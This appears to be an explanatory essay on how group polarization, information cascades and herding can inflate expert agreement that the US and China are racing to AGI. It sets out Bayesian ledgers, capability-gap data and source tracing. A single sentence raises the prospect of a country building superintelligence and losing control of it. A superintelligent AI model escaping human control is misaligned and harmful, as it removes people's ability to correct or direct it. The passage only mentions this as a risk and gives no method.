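# Group polarization and information cascades among AI strategy experts: how to judge whether agreement on a China race has outrun the evidence

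## How expert opinion can move without new evidence

Group polarization, information cascades and reputational herding can lead people who exchange opinions to state a view more strongly or more uniformly, even though the group as a whole has learned nothing new. Psychologists have studied group polarization since the early 1960s, and economists developed the basic theories of cascades and reputational herding around 1990. Most of the research concerns juries, investors, committees and laboratory volunteers, but it also bears on how much weight to give AI strategy experts when they agree that the United States and China are competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable humans, and superintelligence would far exceed them.

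### The experts and what depends on their judgement

AI strategy experts are the researchers, analysts, company staff, officials and writers who advise on how states and firms should act as AI advances. They share no single profession or journal. They exchange views on web forums, in newsletters, on social media, at invitation-only meetings and through think-tank reports.

Observers have described the AI safety part of this world fairly closely. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, examined its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, with members throughout technology companies, universities and policy organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of research conduct, cites their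 study as a sign that a small, close-knit group has outsized influence on policy and runs some risk of intellectual monoculture. An article in the AI publication Transformer, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, describes researchers who share offices, friends and funders, and who often post their work on the forum LessWrong before (or instead of) sending it to a journal. The article warns of groupthink but also credits these close ties with letting people share information quickly in a fast-moving field. AI safety researchers overlap only partly with specialists on Chinese policy, so these sources don't establish how closely the China specialists depend on one another.

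Governments have reason to care whether such advice is sound. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite that recommendation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and point out that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore disagree widely about who is ahead, and each may enter a crisis believing that it would win. A government may neglect safety and provoke the race it feared if it overestimates its rival's programme, or be overtaken if it underestimates that programme.

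*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has weakened AI regulation in the United States. It quotes senators of both parties saying at a hearing in May 2025 that the country must beat China.

### When agreement is good evidence

Experts may agree about China because they have seen the same good evidence and read it correctly, or because they have copied one another. Agreement alone fits both explanations equally well. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, use "mere clustering" for cases in which people act alike because the same outside factor influences each of them separately, as when everyone on a street opens an umbrella when it rains. They complain that commentators on financial markets see waves of similar behaviour and too quickly conclude that investors are herding irrationally, when the investors may have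 reacted to information that the commentators missed.

Experts can have good reason to defer to one another, as when an analyst who reads no Chinese relies on one who does for some questions. Some evidence suggests that people defer too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments in which players could learn from earlier players' choices. The average player went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified switching. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute these estimates, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets on how far people revise an estimate after hearing an adviser's, gives a similar impression. People moved 37 percent of the way toward the estimates of advisers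 with no particular reputation, and 48 percent when the adviser seemed to be of high quality. Someone who thought an adviser independent and exactly as accurate as themselves would ordinarily move halfway. But the tasks in these studies were mostly small and artificial, with nobody's career at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how much professional analysts defer to colleagues.

How far a reader should move on hearing that another expert agrees is a question of probability. The odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, answers it:

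**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds a person gives the claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and posterior odds are the odds they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

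Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25 percent chance, or prior odds of 1 to 3, that a rival state has a crash programme to build AGI. An analyst then reports that the programme exists. If this analyst would report one 80 percent of the time when it exists and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds rise to 4 to 3, a probability of about 57 percent.

Now a second analyst, just as accurate, says the same. What this adds depends on how the second analyst came to say it:

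- With separate sources and independent errors, the second report has a likelihood ratio of 4 as well. The odds become 16 to 3, or about 84 percent.
- An analyst who studied the first report critically, and who would endorse 90 percent of true reports but only 45 percent of false ones, contributes a ratio of 2. The odds become 8 to 3, or about 73 percent.
- If the second analyst merely repeats whatever the first one writes, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 57 percent.

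The mistake grows quickly with the number of analysts. If a reader hears five analysts, four of whom are repeating the first, and counts all five as independent, the reader will multiply the odds by 4 five times and end up more than 99 percent sure, when the evidence supports only 57 percent.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that when one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds support only if the second was more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who agrees 40 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, adds no support, and neither does someone who always agrees. Goldman says the second expert can pass this test by having a separate route to the facts, like another eyewitness, or by examining the first expert's reasons closely enough to have caught an error. A small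 group of reliable and fairly independent experts can therefore outweigh a larger group that takes its opinions from a few leaders.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle about dependent experts is not true in general and that the formal argument for it uses an illegitimate assumption. Dismissing everyone who follows somebody else is certainly too quick, because a person who is good at choosing whom to follow has exercised judgement, and their agreement may therefore carry information. A reader needs to know how likely any given expert would have been to disagree if the claim were false.

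### Three ways opinion can move

**Group polarization** occurs when a like-minded group discusses an issue and moves to a more extreme position in the direction it already leaned. Many people wrongly take the name to mean a split into two camps. In an example from Chicago Booth's *Polarization: One Reason Groups Fail*, colleagues rate the chance that a product will reach a sales target on a scale from zero to eight. If their median rating before they talk is six, the group will usually settle on seven; if it is three, the group will usually settle on two. Conformity alone would have drawn people toward the middle of the group.

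Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, gives the two main explanations for group polarization. A group that leans one way produces more arguments on that side, so its members hear a lopsided selection. People also adjust their positions to compare well with the rest of the group. In one imagined case, most members of an internet discussion group fear that China is spying on the United States with official connivance. Sunstein expects them to end up believing in something like a cover-up.

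A group that moves to a more extreme view after discussion need not be making a mistake. Suppose three colleagues start at even odds on a claim, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each should then put the odds at 2 to 1, and once they share their evidence, all three should put them at 8 to 1. If they had all read the same news story instead, they should stay at 2 to 1. An outsider who sees only the move to 8 to 1 can't tell whether the evidence was independent or shared. Sunstein's *Fragmentation and Cybercascades* notes that discussion among like-minded people also fuelled the antislavery and civil rights movements, and that an extreme view may be the better one.

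In an **information cascade**, people rationally follow earlier choices whatever their own evidence says, so their evidence never reaches others. Economists call the evidence a person holds independently of what others have said a private signal. For example, Ann is choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. She has heard good things about the one on the left and goes in. Bob has also heard good things about it, and follows. Carol has read a poor review of it, but she presumes Ann and Bob had their reasons, decides that two favourable hints outweigh her unfavourable one, and goes in too. Dan now sees three diners, but he can learn nothing about the food from Carol's choice, because she would have gone in whatever she had read.

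Nobody in the queue behaves foolishly, and Carol may sincerely believe that she picked the better restaurant. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, show that cascades arise because later people can see what earlier people did but not what they knew. If the diners had posted their hints on the door, evidence would have kept accumulating and later diners would eventually have settled on the better place. A coarse choice, such as yes or no, makes the problem worse because it hides how strong each person's evidence was. Cascades are also fragile. They form on little evidence, and everyone in them knows it, so modest public news can overturn a long run of agreement. The order of arrival matters too. If Carol had arrived first, the whole queue might have gone next door.

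**Reputational herding** is stating the view others state because disagreement would make one look less able or less loyal. For example, a junior employee who doubts a sales plan may keep the doubt private and praise the plan after hearing two senior colleagues praise it. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, first modelled this behaviour among managers, who may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they themselves know in order to protect their standing in the job market. In their model, able managers tend to see the same things, so a manager who dissents looks less able. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that model, showed that this correlation among able managers strengthens herding but is not necessary for it. Even without it, someone who hears a respected colleague speak first may conclude that the colleague is probably right and that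 a dissenter will probably end up looking wrong.

One way to detect reputational herding is to ask people for their views privately. Sunstein notes that in experiments where a unanimous group gives an obviously wrong answer, people go along with the error far less often when they can answer privately. Another way is to compare people of similar ability whose career incentives differ. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compared stock analysts who had won awards with runners-up of similar ability, and its overall results fit the theory. Reputational herding should also survive minor contrary news better than a cascade does, because the news doesn't remove the penalty for dissent.

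| Explanation | What it changes | What it needs | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group polarization | Private belief | A shared initial leaning; exposure to one another's views; few opposing arguments | After discussion, opinions lie further out than the earlier average, on the same side, and private answers move too |
| Information cascade | Use of one's own evidence | Visible choices made in sequence; hidden reasons; coarse options; private signals of limited strength | Early choices decide later ones; people hold contrary evidence they did not act on; small public news can reverse the agreement |
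| Reputational herding | Public statement | An audience that judges the speaker; a cost to dissent | Public and private answers differ; statements vary with what the speaker stands to lose |
| Shared good evidence | Private belief, for sound reasons | Strong evidence that each expert can examine | People who worked separately reach the same view; opinion follows the evidence in both directions |

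Real groups rarely fit only one of these patterns. When an analyst agrees in public to protect their career, the next reader takes the agreement as another informed judgement, so reputational herding can start or prolong a cascade. Good evidence may also have persuaded the first few experts, while most later experts copied them. In that case the claim could be true, but the number of supporters would still make the evidence look stronger than it is.

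### An order of work

Anyone deciding how much weight to give expert agreement on a China race should first state exactly what is being claimed, because the idea of a race combines several claims that need different evidence, and experts who agree on one may differ on another. They should then trace each claim to its sources, since a dozen reports that draw on one speech or leaked document contain little more information than the speech or document itself. Next, they can look separately for signs of each mechanism: shifts after discussion, deference to earlier judgements, and gaps between what experts say in public and in private. Finding a mechanism would not show how much it mattered, so they also need to compare how opinion and evidence changed over time. Where the existing record cannot settle the matter, they can collect new judgements from experts who write down their views and reasons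 before learning what the others think.

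## Split the race claim into parts and set out the evidence for each

News reports usually present the race as a single claim. For example, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China as racing to build ever more powerful models while both voice worries about them. It is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this. China might build excellent models without wanting AGI, or want AGI but lack the chips to build it. Even if both countries were racing toward AGI, the winner might gain only a few months' advantage.

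The claim becomes checkable once a reader divides it and writes each part as a statement that could turn out false. Five parts cover most of what people mean by it:

| Part | A version that could turn out false | Public evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best released Chinese model trails the best released American one by six months or less | Plentiful: repeated tests by several organisations |
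| Company aims | At least one leading Chinese developer puts most of its research effort into reaching AGI | Little: public statements, few budgets |
| State aims | China's leaders have made reaching AGI before the United States a funded priority | Little: published plans, but almost no view of how leaders decide |
| Resources | Chinese developers will be able to match the largest American training runs by the end of 2028 | Fair: good on spending, poor on smuggled chips and computing rented abroad |
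| Lasting dominance | The first country to build superintelligence would gain power over its rivals that they could not undo within ten years | None that is direct: nobody has built superintelligence |

The cut-off points are a matter of judgement, but a reader should choose them before looking at the evidence. Otherwise one person can take a five-month gap as proof of a close race and another as proof of a safe lead.

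Calls for a new Manhattan Project make sense only if several of these statements are true together. If each of the five had a 70 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 percent. They aren't independent, because a government that wanted AGI would also spend more on chips, so the joint probability should be higher than 17 percent, though it can't exceed 70 percent.

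### How far Chinese models lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of capability. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and hacking. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's published results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included tasks that were not public.

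The gap looked smaller by summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company released in June, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December overall. On hacking tasks, it matched an Anthropic model only four months older. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) four to seven months behind on narrow hacking tests. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

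Other widely quoted figures make the two countries look nearly level. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead, according to Caixin Global (2026) and Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent.

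Two models can score within a few percent of each other on a test and still be many months apart in capability. CAISI's method, which comes from the scoring of school exams, shows why. It gives each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between them sets the odds that the model solves the task. Every 400 points multiply those odds by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point lead makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better on any given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. On an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.8 percent, a gap of less than three points. The actual scores show the same pattern. DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100 percent on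 one set of competition mathematics problems, but 44 percent to 78 percent on a software benchmark that CAISI keeps private.

Results also depend on which skill the testers choose. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the leading American models in one evaluator's test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios covered the launch under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. The testers asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network,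 Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Neither the coding test nor these preliminary cyber tests can settle the overall gap, because each covers only one kind of skill.

Even the size of the gap in months depends on how it is defined. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that capabilities jump with each release, so a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an American one. Suppose it scores between an American model released nine months earlier and a better one released six months earlier. Matching it to the weaker model overstates the gap at nine months, and matching it to the stronger one understates it at six. Fitting a smooth line through each country's releases avoids this choice.

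Another dispute is over how much Chinese companies rely on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) to stay close. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and in September 2026 three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. If distillation explains most of China's progress, Chinese developers could follow closely for years without being able to take the lead. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, doubts in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that it explains so much. Chan told a House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the papers Chinese laboratories publish.

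The broad tests support a gap of roughly four to eight months in mid-2026. The near-parity figures are poor guides to performance on hard tasks. In late November, commentators still disagreed about whether the gap was growing or shrinking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested the lag could reach nine months. A day later Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, stressed that China has dozens of strong developers, while the United States has three leading ones.

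### Whether Chinese companies aim at AGI

Chan says that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about trying to achieve AGI, but that the industry as a whole focuses on making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and building AI into physical products such as cars and robots.

Talk of AGI is weak evidence that a company is pursuing it, because such talk is easy and may help the company hire researchers and raise money. Commercial behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes Chinese developers as businesses fighting one another for survival. Z.ai earns over 60 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, and MiniMax earns about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. But American companies that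 openly pursue AGI also sell chatbots and coding tools, so needing revenue doesn't rule out wanting AGI.

Chan attributes Chinese companies' focus on efficiency partly to American export controls and a shortage of capital, which keep them from training on the American scale. A company that builds small, cheap models because it can't get enough chips may train larger ones when it can. The best evidence of its aims would be how it divides its computing power between serving customers and training larger models, and how that division changes when it gets more chips, but outsiders can rarely see those figures.

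### Whether the Chinese state aims at AGI

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology that makes the rest of the economy more productive, and that AGI is not their goal. China's 2017 AI plan and its more recent AI+ Initiative both aim to use AI in manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services. The latest five-year plan, the 15th, prioritises robots and other machines that use AI. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" on computer chips to break through American export controls, and Chan compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project.

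The chip programme is strong evidence of technological rivalry but very weak evidence of a state AGI project, though that comparison makes it easy to mistake the programme for one. A government set on AGI would need its own supply of chips, but so would one that wanted factory robots, modern weapons and freedom from American pressure.

Graylin also points out that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that suggest no H200s had been sold. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have let its developers buy them. But Beijing might have held back to protect its own chipmakers, believing that independence in five years was worth a delay now. Graylin also says that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was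 achieving before its R1 model became famous in January 2025, which would be odd if the Chinese state had been directing the work.

Rendall and colleagues, who regard a race to superintelligence as extremely dangerous, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent" on one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the Chinese Communist Party is building military and technological power to overturn the present world order, and that it proposes international AI rules because it expects Americans to obey them while it cheats. Even if they are right, the party could have these aims without believing that AGI is near or making a special effort to reach it first.

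The public record can't exclude a secret programme. Suppose a government with one would leave it out of its published plans 60 percent of the time, and a government without one would publish plans that don't mention one 95 percent of the time. The silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.63, and a reader who thought a secret programme was 25 percent likely should lower that to about 17 percent. If the first figure is 90 percent instead, the ratio rises to 0.95 and the silence hardly matters. Much of the disagreement about Chinese aims is about how likely the government would be to hide such a programme, which nobody outside the Chinese leadership can measure.

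### Whether China has the chips and money

The largest American advantage is in spending. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. These figures cover somewhat different things, but no plausible correction would close a ninefold gap. Chan judges that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power and a race to AGI.

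Chinese developers can raise money, though. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but by CAISI's figures its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July.

Chinese AI companies can sell shares more easily than they can buy chips. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese makers had about 41 percent. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. Each one performs well below Nvidia's best, so Huawei links many together, which uses more electricity. Export controls also keep Chinese factories from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and their older equipment produces fewer working chips at a higher cost. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

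China's position is much better on electricity. It added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, mostly solar and wind, while American AI companies warn that power shortages are slowing their data centres. Cheap power helps China only if it has chips to run, so for the next few years the chip shortage probably matters more.

The least certain figure is how much computing power Chinese companies obtain by other routes. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Singapore prosecution over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. Neither example gives a total. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their article, so the examples need checking against the original reports before anyone relies on them. Chan thinks smuggling and overseas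 computing likely help explain why Chinese laboratories have kept so close to American ones.

### Whether being first would bring lasting dominance

This part rests entirely on argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the prize could be enormous because superintelligence could speed up every later military invention. A country that had it alone might find a way to track hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stopped any counterattack. Its rivals' nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it, giving it what the authors call a "strategic monopoly". They also allow for a smaller prize, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure but leave its nuclear forces intact.

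They expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to the prize, by cyberattack or by bombing data centres, because the prize would threaten every other state's survival. A country could then be ahead for years and never get to use its lead, which complicates the case for racing.

Graylin doubts that the prize exists, because AI improves continuously with no finish line and competitors copy each advance within months. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Armed forces are also slow to adopt new models. Approval for the most sensitive American military uses can take over 12 months, which is longer than most estimates of the lead over China. These points are strong evidence against dominance through AI much like today's, but weaker evidence against dominance through superintelligence. Superintelligence might help its owner invent better weapons, which an atomic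 bomb couldn't do, and a government that believed it had a decisive advantage might skip the approval process.

The crux is how fast AI would improve once it did most of the research on its own successors. If one country is seven months ahead and capability, on some suitable measure, doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 1.5 times as capable as the follower's. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead makes them 128 times as capable. The follower would also speed up when it reached that stage, but the leader might have acted by then. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. They also report political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

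Talk of winning the race also leaves out the possibility that a country builds superintelligence first and loses control of it, in which case no government would dominate.

### What the two sides actually dispute

People who call the competition real and people who call the race a fiction often have different parts in mind. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China technology, yet they agree that China is behind in both models and chips. Graylin thinks Washington has misdiagnosed the race. He accepts that the competition and the dangers are real, and mainly denies that the two countries are pursuing the same goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh titled his 2026 chapter on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues cite it, but their own worry is that American racing could make the race real.

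They do disagree directly on some points. Graylin puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, well below what CAISI and Epoch AI measured. The authors also differ over whether Beijing would keep an agreement and whether a lead could last. If a survey records only whether an expert thinks there is a race, it won't show where the expert stands on these points.

### How to keep a dated ledger

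With a ledger, the reader can check later which evidence changed a judgement and whether it should have. Each row should record the date, one item of evidence, the part of the claim it bears on, and whether it is direct evidence (such as a budget, test score or official plan) or commentary. The reader then estimates the item's likelihood ratio. The probabilities below are illustrative guesses and refer to the five statements in the table at the start of the section.

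| Date | Item | Part | Kind of evidence | If true / if false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2026 | AI+ and the five-year plan stress uses of AI, not AGI (Chan) | State aims | Official plans, second-hand | 60% / 95% | 0.63 |
| 16 April 2026 | Four US companies plan $650 billion in a year; Alibaba plans $53 billion over three (Chan) | Resources | Budgets, second-hand | 15% / 60% | 0.25 |
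| 16 April 2026 | DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of reaching AGI (Chan) | Company aims | Company statements, second-hand | 90% / 60% | 1.5 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind (CAISI) | Capability | Test score | 20% / 50% | 0.4 |
| 20 July 2026 | Open-weight models are four to seven months behind on hacking tests (Clark) | Capability | Test score, second-hand | 50% / 25% | 2 |
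| 2026 | An essay argues that AI has no finish line (Graylin) | Lasting dominance | Commentary | 50% / 50% | 1 |

Someone who began with even odds that the gap was six months or less would multiply those odds by 0.4 and then by 2, ending at 0.8 to 1, or 44 percent. If they gave the British result a ratio of 3 instead of 2, they would end at 55 percent. The two tests leave the question close to even, so an expert who was certain either way would need other evidence.

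Graylin's essay gets a likelihood ratio of 1 because analysts would be equally likely to publish such essays whether or not a first mover could dominate. A reader persuaded by its reasoning should still change their mind, and should add any new facts in it as separate rows.

Reports that repeat the same fact share one row in the ledger. For example, Caixin Global and Business Today both carried Stanford's 2.7 percent figure, but Stanford calculated it once. Old rows stay when newer tests appear, but their ratios should move toward 1 as they age, because an eight-month gap in April is only a rough guide to the gap in December.

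It also helps to write down in advance what would count as strong evidence on the parts that are hard to observe. For the Chinese state's aims, a published budget for an AGI programme might have a ratio of 10, a sudden decision to let developers buy every foreign chip they could get might have a ratio of 2, and another year in which Beijing refused such chips might have a ratio of 0.5.

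## Trace the claim to its sources and count the independent ones

A ledger works only if the reader notices when two items rely on the same fact. This was easy with Stanford's 2.7 percent figure because both outlets named Stanford. More often, an author paraphrases, cites a summary instead of the original, or cites nobody. Economists use the term correlation neglect for the resulting mistake of treating reports that share a source as independent.

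### How to trace a statement

Tracing takes four steps:

1. Collect statements that assert one part of the race claim, for instance that China's leaders have made reaching AGI first a funded priority.
2. Look up what each statement cites, then what that source cites, and continue until the chain reaches direct evidence (a budget, a test result, an official plan, a witness) or an author who cites nothing.
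3. Group the statements by root, meaning the place where the chain ends.
4. Give each root one row in the ledger and one likelihood ratio, however many statements lead to it.

Many statements drop out at the first step because they assert nothing about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes President Biden's January 2025 farewell address, where he stated a goal by insisting that America, not China, must lead the world on AI. The same article quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that the country was in an arms race with China over AI. That statement is a description, but it leaves open whether the Chinese state, Chinese companies or both are racing. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, writes of a barely controlled race between two superpowers, and a reader would have to check the body of the paper to see which parts of the claim this covers.

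Titles can mislead too. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that states are in two different contests with different rules. Someone could accept that and still think the superpowers are racing, although the subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One", looks like a denial.

A literature review is a convenient place to start collecting sources. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews academic and policy writing that compares AI rivalry to the Cold War, and covers both the case for the comparison and ways to challenge it.

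If an author cites no sources, shared mistakes may reveal the source. Two people working separately can easily arrive at the same correct figure but are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong one. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*, notes that the US-China commission's 2024 report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Many people make that mistake, so finding it in a later report would be weak evidence of copying. An identical error in a budget figure would be much stronger evidence.

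### A chain that ends in nothing

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. When officials asked for a source, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch.

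Suppose an official had nonetheless put the claim in a memo, a think-tank analyst had cited the memo, and a senator had cited the analyst. Each source would have looked more authoritative than the last, but the only evidence would still have been whatever Altman had heard. If a person seeking funds would make such a claim equally often whether or not the project existed, the claim's likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio could be a little higher, because a real project might start rumours.

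Tracing a claim back and finding no evidence for it doesn't show that the claim is false. The evidence that China had no such project comes from the official's inquiry, and its strength depends on how likely the inquiry would have been to uncover a project China was hiding.

The story about Altman also comes from a single source, a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Kanchwala's *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026) and Futurism all retell it, and Farrow and Marantz discussed their reporting on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). A reader who met the story in all four places should count it once. Futurism describes one official who looked into the claim, whereas Kanchwala writes that intelligence agencies found no evidence of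 the programme. A search by several agencies would be much better evidence than one person's inquiry, so a careful reader would check the New Yorker article instead of choosing between the summaries.

### The race claim from 2017 to 2026

The longest chain of sources in the American debate begins with direct evidence. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry (about $190 billion by Lovely's conversion). Lovely compares this with a commercial forecast for 2030 that put the Chinese market at $155 billion and the American one at $224 billion, and concludes that the plan describes ordinary industrial growth. American readers took it as more than that. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, in a sponsored article in The Atlantic, described a technological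 contest at least as consequential as the space race.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission may have gathered its own evidence, so a reader should check what it cites for each part of the claim before assuming that it only repeats the 2017 plan.

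The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes them as a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing hardware behind the most advanced AI. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo recalls that officials at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, and that during 2021 and 2022 the worry narrowed to China misusing it or reaching AGI first.

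The controls were an American decision, so they are evidence of what American officials believed. That judgement wasn't independent of the commission's. Transformer, relying on reporting by WIRED, traces the controls to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission. A reader who followed only footnotes would miss this link, because people don't cite anyone when they take their views from one job to the next.

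The controls also affected later evidence. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American restrictions, and China's drive to make its own chips is partly a response to being cut off. Someone who cites that drive as proof that China was already racing in 2022 may be citing an effect of American policy.

According to Transformer, three ideas spread among Washington policymakers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would keep a lasting advantage. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Officials in one administration read the same briefings, so a dozen such conversations contain far fewer than a dozen independent judgements.

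*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and that the idea reached the mainstream in June 2024, when the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay *Situational Awareness*. That October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed that allied democracies scale up AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. Amodei credited the strategy to a draft from RAND, a research organisation.

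These essays supply much of the later argument about lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out that argument mainly by quoting people who make it. Of the first 28 notes in its chapter on the argument, nine cite Aschenbrenner, five cite *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, and four cite Amodei. Somebody who met the argument in 28 places could easily have met the same three sources in 18 of them. The notes are not a fair sample of everyone who holds the view, because Amadori, Behrens and colleagues chose whom to quote and prominent writers are quoted more.

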